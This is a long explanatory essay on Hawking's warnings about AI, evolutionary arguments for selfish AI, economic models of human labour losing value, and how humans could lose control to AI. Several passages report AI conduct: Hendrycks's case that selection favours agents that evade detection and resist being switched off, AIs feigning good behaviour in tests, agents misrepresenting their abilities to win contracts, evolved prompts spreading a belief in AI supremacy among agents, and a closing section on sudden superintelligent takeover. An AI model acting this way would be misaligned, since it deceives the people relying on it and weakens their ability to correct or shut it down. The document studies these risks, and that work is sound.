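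Hawking told the teacher on Reddit, with some justification, that the media often misrepresent what people say. But he had also told the BBC that humans would be superseded, without saying "may" or "likely".

### How AI researchers replied

Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of it "for a decently long time". Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, responded to the BBC interview with a short video introducing AI. Royston Ingram, who reported on it for the college, counted Shanahan among the many academics who were less pessimistic.

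David Dowe, a computer scientist in Australia, shared Hawking's concern. In The Conversation, he traced it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who warned in 1967 that machine intelligence would probably arrive suddenly. Within a month or so, people would go from having no practical experience with it to having a very intelligent machine, and would face all the dangers of their inexperience. Dowe also thought that people were already handing over responsibility to machines that make mistakes, and cited power cuts caused by computer errors. He thought such systems might become too fast to correct, and hard even to turn off, without ever "consciously taking control".

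The most direct rebuttal came from Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who also worked on the control of military robots. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop called Hawking "simultaneously wrong and right". He argued that Hawking was wrong because computers lack the genuine understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight that human minds have. Bishop agreed that machines might threaten humanity, but he thought the danger came from autonomous weapons too stupid to avoid escalating a conflict.

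Even if Bishop's first two points are true, they do little to weaken Hawking's argument. A machine without understanding or feelings could still harm humans while pursuing its goal, as the dam builders harm the ants in Hawking's analogy. A lack of mathematical insight would matter more if it stopped machines from designing better machines, but Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. Bishop's warning about weapons still holds, and Hawking shared it.

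The AI pioneer Maggie Boden, who spoke at the Cambridge opening in 2016, also worried about AI's limitations. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* quotes her as saying that these "present grave dangers given uncritical use".

### What did his reputation as a physicist add?

Hawking's reputation drew attention to the subject. Dowe thought the warning deserved a quick response because it came from someone so "high profile, able and credible". At the Cambridge opening, Hawking said that in 2014 he and others had called for more research, and that he was glad someone had listened.

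It gave his argument much less support. Physics bears on whether matter can be arranged to think better than a brain does. But even on that question, Hawking disagreed with another eminent physicist, Roger Penrose, whose work on mathematical insight Bishop had cited. In Beijing, Hawking said that computers' victories at chess and Go showed there was no essential difference between a brain and a computer. Those victories show only that computers can beat people at these games, which Penrose could accept without changing his view.

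Knowing about black holes does not help anyone predict how fast AI will improve or what goals it will have. A Slashdot reader made this point by citing Linus Pauling, the great chemist who later promoted huge doses of vitamin C. Hawking took his account of the intelligence explosion from Good and his account of machine goals from Omohundro, and he credited both. The science writer Michael Brooks, quoted in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018), found the book's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". His criticism is fair, but borrowed arguments can still be good. Russell, who also signed the 2014 article, was a better authority on AI than Hawking.

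## Do faster-improving machines have to displace humans?

Hawking thought that humans would be superseded because they evolve slowly, but evolving slowly does not always lead to displacement. Some bacteria can go through dozens of generations in a day, and people have lived alongside them for as long as there have been people. Hawking's argument needs two more premises, which he left out when he made it to the BBC. They are the third and fourth in this list:

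1. Humans evolve slowly, and machines will improve much faster.
2. So machines will overtake humans in ability and keep pulling ahead.
3. Humans and machines compete for the same limited resources.
4. Nothing regulates the competition, so the more capable side takes whatever it can.
5. So humans will be superseded.

The open question about the intelligence explosion is whether machines would keep improving for long enough to overtake people. Even if they did, they might not displace humans. Humans have far surpassed both gorillas and rats, but the two have fared very differently. Gorillas are endangered, largely because people hunt them and take their forests, while rats do well on what people throw away. Laws that restrain people have done much to protect the remaining gorillas.

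Competition between AI developers, or between countries, is harder to restrain. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi thinks this happened with the rise of agriculture. A world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent such a future. With a strong defensive advantage, a group could keep what it has without matching its rivals. There is no world government, and countries coordinate only weakly on AI, so the premise that nothing regulates the competition is more plausible than it may sound.

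### A smaller share of a larger economy

In 1996 Hawking said that unimproved humans would "die out, or become unimportant", as if the two outcomes were much the same. Some arithmetic shows how different they are.

Suppose AI systems produce 1 per cent of the world's output, and their output grows by 30 per cent a year while human output grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of AI output to human output then rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so AI output matches human output after about 20 years and is 99 times as large after about 40.

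| Year | Human economy | AI economy | AI share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 9% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 52% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 92% |
| 40 | 323 | 36,119 | 99% |

In this scenario, people become economically unimportant without losing anything they had. By year 20, the human economy has grown 1.8-fold but no longer makes up most of the total. By year 40, it is more than three times its original size but makes up less than 1 per cent of the total.

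The example assumes that people keep control of their part of the economy, and it sets aside whether they could still earn wages. It also assumes that the AI economy can grow 36,000-fold without taking anything people need, which is hard to believe if both share one planet.

### What happens when resources run short

Ecologists have a standard equation for a population that shares its resources with a competitor. Applied to people and AI, it is:

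dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aA)/K)

H is the number of people, and dH/dt is the rate at which that number changes. r is the rate at which the population would grow if resources were plentiful. K is the largest number of people that the resources could support if there were no AI. A is the number of AI systems, and a is the amount of resources each one uses, as a fraction of what one person needs. So aA is the number of people that the resources used by AI could support.

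The human population grows when H + aA is less than K and shrinks when it is more. If aA settles below K, the population settles at K − aA. Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people, and a trillion AI systems each use one five-hundredth of a person's resources. Together they use as much as 2 billion people would, which leaves room for 8 billion humans, or one for every 125 AI systems. Humans die out only if aA rises to K and stays at or above it, which in this example would happen if each AI system used five times as much.

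The growth rate r affects how quickly the population reaches K − aA, but not the value of K − aA. People could multiply twice as fast and still end up at 8 billion, or at zero. The equation also has no term for intelligence. Faster improvement in machines matters only if it changes a, A or K, and those changes could raise or lower the human population. More efficient machines would each use fewer resources, and AI that found new sources of energy could raise K. But if machines also became cheaper, there would probably be more of them.

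Suppose people and AI systems compete for the same resources, which could support ten billion people if machines used none. If only scarcity stops AI systems from multiplying, and they can get by on scarcer resources than people can, they will eventually leave too little for anyone to live on. If people could enforce a law that reserved a tenth of all resources for humans, a billion people would survive however capable the machines became. This model is crude, since people need food and machines need electricity and metals, but both need land, water and energy.

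### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Whether AI would leave enough for people depends partly on how AI systems behave. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that evolution will tend to make them behave selfishly. He starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Any population that meets these conditions evolves by natural selection, even if it has no DNA.

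AI seems to meet the conditions for natural selection, since companies adapt AI systems to different jobs, build new systems from old ones, and imitate the ones that sell.

Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. He compares an AI agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it will tend to do better for its owner, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that a company can easily switch off is less likely to last than one the company cannot run without. None of this requires an AI to want to survive, just as male lions that kill cubs fathered by other males spread their own genes whether or not they intend to.

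He expects the process to be fast because it depends on the number of generations rather than years, and machines could eventually go through many generations in minutes.

Animals also evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks thinks the reasons they do so would not lead AIs to help people. An animal may help another that can return the favour, and humans would have little to offer an AI that was better at everything. It may help its relatives because they share its genes, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

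The problem with the argument is that "selfish" covers too much. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others. He therefore counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans. The same definition would cover the power loom. Companies do copy AI systems that automate work, but this is weak evidence that they will end up with systems that would take the resources people need to live.

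### What competition could take away from people

Hendrycks worried about how competition would affect machines. Nearly twenty years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) raised a similar worry about people who had become machines.

Bostrom imagines people copying their minds into computers, and these copies, called uploads, outsourcing their thinking. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads that preferred to think for themselves would be less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and over time the others would outcompete them. The result could be an enormously rich society of specialised modules, with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

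In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom argues that evolution could remove these things even though it produced minds that enjoy them, because people today are badly adapted to their own circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Because people have few children and take years to raise them, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population, which leaves a surplus to spend on other things. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average incomes would fall to roughly what an upload needs to keep running.

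Play and art might survive if they worked as signals, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that they would, because future minds could hire an auditor to inspect them directly, much as banks already prefer financial statements to a Rolex as evidence of a customer's wealth.

Bostrom also distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". People who still valued love and games might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking, as in the growth example above. He doubts that they could protect their property forever, and he considers even the milder outcome a disaster because of what they could have done with the rest of that wealth.

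But he does not think a direct struggle for the same resources must end in extinction. Unlike plants and animals, intelligent beings can form alliances. If binding commitments became possible, some of the weaker kind might join the winning side early in return for permanent protection.

Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to trust evolution to keep producing things we value. He does not predict either scenario, and nobody has uploaded a human mind. His claim seems right, and it does not depend on uploads. People who hand one decision after another to AI because their rivals do so are under similar pressure.

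### Are AI systems more like dogs or wolves?

Dogs evolved under Lewontin's three conditions, and many breeds are gentle and obedient. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so gentleness helped a dog leave descendants. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this example against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that he establishes natural selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection in the wild.

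Boudry and Friederich argue that the key question is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI is more thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign large parts at once, whereas blind evolution mostly works through small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

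Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He argued that competition forces breeders to select whatever keeps them in business, which may not be what is safest. He concluded that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not very useful for AI. That conclusion goes too far, because customers and regulators can make safety profitable, but his argument does show that human control over reproduction is not enough to ensure safety. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

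Breeders can also misjudge what they are breeding. Müller and colleagues point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by how they behave in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. An AI might also behave well in order to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the deception cannot explain how it became selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it gives little reassurance if AI becomes selfish in some other way.

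The two camps agree more than they seem to in their exchange. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this resembles his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI. He takes feral AI seriously, and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He thinks it gives a firmer reason for worry than Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, which Hawking had cited.

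Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. But control can weaken gradually as AI does more of the work of building new models. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

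The comparison with dogs is a much weaker answer to Bostrom, because in his scenarios the breeders themselves are competing, and those who keep time for love and games fall behind those who don't. Even perfect control over every AI would not help if owners felt forced to use their AIs to compete in this way. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind we value, but a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. He concludes that such a policy could last only under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance, and some of these would be dangerous themselves.

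### Experiments on selection among AI agents

Researchers have begun to test these arguments in small artificial populations. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers, one per round for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

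In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Average accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 94 per cent over ten runs. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

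Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the change was not statistically significant. So the rewording itself did not cause the collapse.

This experiment partly supports Hendrycks. The agents did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, yet the population became useless at its job without anyone directly rewarding that. Working through a sum takes tokens, so when the market penalised tokens, it also removed the agents that got the sums right. But the experiment also supports Boudry and Friederich, because people had set the prices, and different prices produced accurate agents from the same starting point. The useless agents were not selfish in any sense that threatens people. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues that comes closer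 to what Hendrycks feared. Agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and learned to win by misrepresenting their abilities, although this happened within individual agents, not through selection among them.

Ideas can also spread from one AI to another without anyone copying a model. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find prompts that would make an agent adopt a belief and pass it on. They gave each prompt to one of six agents working on a shared coding project. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

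This is evidence that harmful traits don't always spread best. It also shows that regulating the competition can take little effort, at least for now. Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that larger and more capable populations of agents would give more virulent ideas a chance to evolve.

### Could humans and AI evolve as one?

All of these arguments treat humans and AI as separate. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether humans and AI might become so dependent on each other that they evolve as a single unit. Such mergers are rare. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years of life, and some of them did not involve a merger.

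The main example in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* is the origin of complex cells, when two independent organisms became one. The descendants of one partner are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. A mitochondrion cannot reproduce outside a cell, so outcompeting its host would give it no evolutionary advantage.

Close cooperation between people and AI would not be enough to make them a single unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection acted on the whole. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) had suggested how this might happen. Parents would pass on their genes, and someone would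 copy the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to the child's. Families whose devices served them well might then have more surviving children, who would inherit both the genes and the algorithms.

Today, by contrast, a company can run the same AI model for millions of unrelated people and replace it a few months later, and the model's success does not depend on how many children its users have. As long as AI can be copied without its human partners, competition may favour systems that do without them. A merger would remove the conflict over resources only if it prevented this separate copying, and nobody has proposed a convincing way to do that.

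Merging with AI might not leave people in charge either. "Many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy", though the results were more complex and stable, according to a press release about the proposal on the German science news service idw. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, but have lost most of their genes and depend on the cell for nearly everything. People who merged with AI in a similar way could survive and multiply and still be disempowered.

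## Could human work lose its economic value?

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He expected human labour to become less important in production, as horses did when farmers bought tractors. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were as strong as before, but a tractor did the same work for less than they cost to keep.

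The comparison with horses is right about wages, because nothing in economics guarantees that a person's work will pay enough to live on. People usually reply that new technology creates new jobs, but those jobs help workers only if machines can't do them more cheaply. New technology created work for horses too, and for decades the railways needed them to haul goods to and from stations.

But horses owned nothing and could not vote, so when their work lost its value, they had no other way to get fed. Many people own homes, shares or pensions, and voters can elect governments that tax machines' owners and pay everyone else. People are also customers, and they sometimes prefer to buy from one another. So even if wages fell almost to nothing, people could still have enough to live on, provided they kept their property and political power.

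### Comparative advantage and the 50-cent wage

Many economists doubt that wages would fall so far, because of a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because making one thing takes time away from making another. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a popular version of this argument in which AIs are to humans as humans are to ants. The AIs might still trade with humans, because they would have better uses for their own time.

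Suppose an AI that costs 5 dollars an hour can make 100 units of A or 10 units of B in that hour, while a person can make one unit of either. The AI gives up ten units of A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in B, even though the AI makes it ten times as fast. If the AI makes A and people make B, one hour of AI time and ten hours of human work produce 100 A and 10 B. If they swap jobs, the same hours produce only 10 of each.

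This shows that trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much the person earns. If anyone can hire more AI time at 5 dollars an hour, a B made by AI costs 50 cents. A person takes an hour to make one, so no employer will pay them more than 50 cents an hour.

If computing power is scarce, AI time rents for whatever the highest bidder will pay, and the limit on wages rises with the rent.

| Rent for an hour of AI time (dollars) | Cost of one A by machine | Cost of one B by machine | Most a person can earn in an hour |
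|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

At a rent of 500 dollars, people could earn good wages making B. But high rents encourage companies to build data centres, which brings the rent back down. Better AI also lowers the limit on wages. If an AI could make ten times as much of both goods for the same 5 dollars, a machine-made B would cost 5 cents, and a person could earn no more than that in an hour.

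A wage of 50 cents an hour is less terrible than it sounds if people need only A and B. It buys one B or ten A, which is at least as much as the person could make alone in that hour. The problem is things in fixed supply, such as land. Someone who earns 5 dollars for a ten-hour day can't rent a room if a data centre would pay 20 dollars a day for the land under it.

### A race between automation and investment

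In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled how wages might change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task people can. Their model divides all work into small tasks that vary in complexity, measured by how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

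Capital here means machines, computers and buildings, and one unit of it can replace one worker on any automated task. Wages stay high as long as labour is scarce, which is true when:

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If capital per worker falls below the ratio on the right, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone. Some people then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine would cost. Competition between workers lowers everyone's wages to that level.

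Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. The ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks they cannot is then about 1.6. Because this is below 4.6, labour is scarce and earns 66 per cent of all income. If machines could suddenly do 90 per cent of tasks, the ratio would jump to 9. With the model's parameters, the wage would then fall to what a worker would produce with no machines, about 36 per cent of its starting level, even though a tenth of all tasks still required a person.

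Investment can undo the collapse by raising K, as long as some tasks remain for people. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
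| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After a collapse, labour's share of income is L/(K + L), where L is labour and K is capital. The share is 10 per cent with nine units of capital per worker and 1 per cent with 99. In both AGI scenarios the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. At that rate, the share would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in less than 15 years.

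The outlook worsens if production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a tenth of the weight in production, wages peaked after about 10 years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even under business as usual. Automated research could have the opposite effect, making every hour of work more productive and lifting wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they did not combine them in one model, so their work doesn't show which would be stronger.

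### Restrepo's world in which nobody is missed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at where the process might end. He assumes that markets are competitive, that computing power grows without limit, and that AI with enough computing power can do all valuable work, including physical work.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and crafts are probably supplementary. He concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If machines couldn't do one kind, the amount of it would stay fixed and hold back the rest of the economy.

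This is consistent with Ricardo, because comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. Restrepo points out that a large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price. The AI in the example above does this when its time is plentiful.

In Restrepo's model, people who do the same work as machines earn the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce. In the example, an AI can do an hour of human work on B in a tenth of an hour, and that AI time is worth 50 cents. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise companies would automate it.

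Wages can therefore stay positive while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers about 10²¹, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If eight billion workers were paid in proportion to their brains' computing power, their share would fall below 1 per cent once the computers' power had grown between 8 million-fold and 800 million-fold. If that power doubled every year, this would take 23 to 30 years. The measure is crude, since an AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

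Restrepo also argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as they were before AGI. But his pre-AGI economy has no computing power at all, so wages could fall far below today's level and still meet that minimum, much as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that wages and rents combined would still rise. That rise would help workers who owned land but not those who rented.

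### What has happened to jobs so far

None of this has happened yet. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

The best evidence of a change concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

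Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI mostly does tasks itself, and was flat or rising where it mostly helps people. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms or allowed for rising interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before AI was widely used, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

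Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the US government's household survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one did not change this. Both results could be correct if young people who would have become programmers found other work. That would still be a loss for many of them, but a much smaller one than unemployment.

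Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026) analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When a company adopted AI, the junior share of the workforce at its foreign affiliates fell relative to similar affiliates elsewhere. This was mainly because the affiliates employed a larger number of senior people, rather than fewer juniors.

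The models are about wages, and studies disagree on how AI has affected them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI had mainly affected employment, not base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, covered 321 occupations and instead found slower real wage growth in jobs exposed to AI and no detectable effect on employment.

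A study of the freelance marketplace Upwork comes closer to what Restrepo's theory predicts. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers through more than two million contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the categories most exposed to it fell by about 7 per cent. Hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, work history and client ratings became less predictive. Clients have less reason to pay extra for a skill if a machine can supply it.

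*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if its 2005–2019 trend had continued. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of that shortfall.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three paths to 2030, without assigning them probabilities, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, so labour would get 45 per cent of 132, or about 59, instead of 60 per cent of 100. Workers' total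 income would hardly change, and nearly all the gains would go to the owners of capital. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the small effects seen in 2026 can't yet rule any of them out.

### What could keep human work valuable

Physical jobs are the most obvious candidates to keep their value. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other jobs end up 34 per cent higher. A richer economy needs more electricians, and AI can't yet wire a house. However, the model stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Some physical jobs already look less safe. In The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), Uber warns that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run.

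A preference for humans over machines could last longer. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything.

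Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. He thinks that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. This is persuasive when customers want a result, such as a correct diagnosis. It is less persuasive when the human is part of what they are buying, as in a marathon, because more computing power would not make a robot a human runner.

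If people always spent 5 per cent of their income on things that only humans could provide, human earnings from that work would grow as fast as the economy, and labour's share of income could not fall to zero. It could fall to zero if people bought a fixed number of haircuts and concerts while growing ever richer. These jobs would also be less secure if customers could no longer tell people from robots.

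Governments could also slow automation by law. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages keep growing instead of collapsing if a planner starts holding back automation in year 14. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 per cent of what the economy could have produced. A country that did this alone would fall far behind its rivals, and its voters might reasonably prefer to automate and share the proceeds.

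### Income without work

The economy in Restrepo's model becomes far richer as wages lose their importance, so the gains could in principle be shared. He suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Without such a policy, most income would go to whoever owned the computers. Hawking worried about this outcome when he said that the machines' owners might block redistribution.

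Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to spend the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services, and to make full employment a higher priority than cash payments. One of his reasons is that workers with several job offers can demand better treatment. But that bargaining power depends on employers needing workers, and people have much less of it in jobs that exist only because the government pays for them.

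Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, that losing that power could matter more than losing the wages. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A government that lives on taxes from workers has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, while one that lives on oil has less reason to do so. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on both states and companies. Those that get their income from machines would have little economic reason to invest in people, and strikes would no longer threaten them.

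The resource curse is a tendency, not a law, and political scientists dispute how strong it is. Norway found oil and remained a generous democracy. Rich countries also support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners, partly because these people vote and partly because others care about them.

But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still depended on its citizens as workers and soldiers. Pensioners live among working relatives whom the state needs. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people at once, so these examples offer only limited reassurance. A legal right to a share of AI income would last only as long as someone could enforce it, which makes losing political control a more serious danger than losing wages. In 2026 workers can still strike and governments still depend on their taxes, so workers are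 better able to secure such a right now than they would be if their work lost its value.

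## How could humans lose control to AI systems?

People could lose control suddenly, if a superintelligence with the wrong goals overpowered them, or gradually, as companies, governments and culture stopped depending on people. They could also choose to hand over control because they expected machines to make better decisions. These routes can overlap. *Keep The Future Human*, a pessimistic essay on artificial general intelligence, predicts that we "will lose (or cede) control to it".

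### What does it mean to be in control?

Much of the research on losing control never says what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Control in this sense has four requirements, which a town trying to keep its river from flooding can illustrate:

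- **Setting goals.** The townspeople must be able to agree on what they want, and change their minds later.
- **A control loop.** Gauges measure the river, someone decides when to close the floodgates, and the gates close.
- **Enough capacity for whatever goes wrong.** Gates that take six hours to close are useless against a flood that arrives in two.
- **Aligned parts.** If the gate operators earn a bonus for keeping the river open to ships, the town has a problem.

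A town could let an AI run its gauges and gates and still be in control, as long as people could give the AI a different goal and it would pursue that goal.

Other researchers use "control" to mean control over the AI itself. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* sets a demanding standard, under which people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Meeting it would not always be enough. If shutting down an AI would flood a town, the town would have little control over the AI even with a perfect off switch.

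People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated false readings made the river gauges useless, the town could no longer protect itself, but nothing else would have gained control. Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, people have been losing control in various ways for a long time. Disempowerment is narrower and worse, because it is lasting and affects humanity as a whole.

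### A sudden takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California make the strongest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Engineers do not write an AI's goals into it. They train it, which means adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well.
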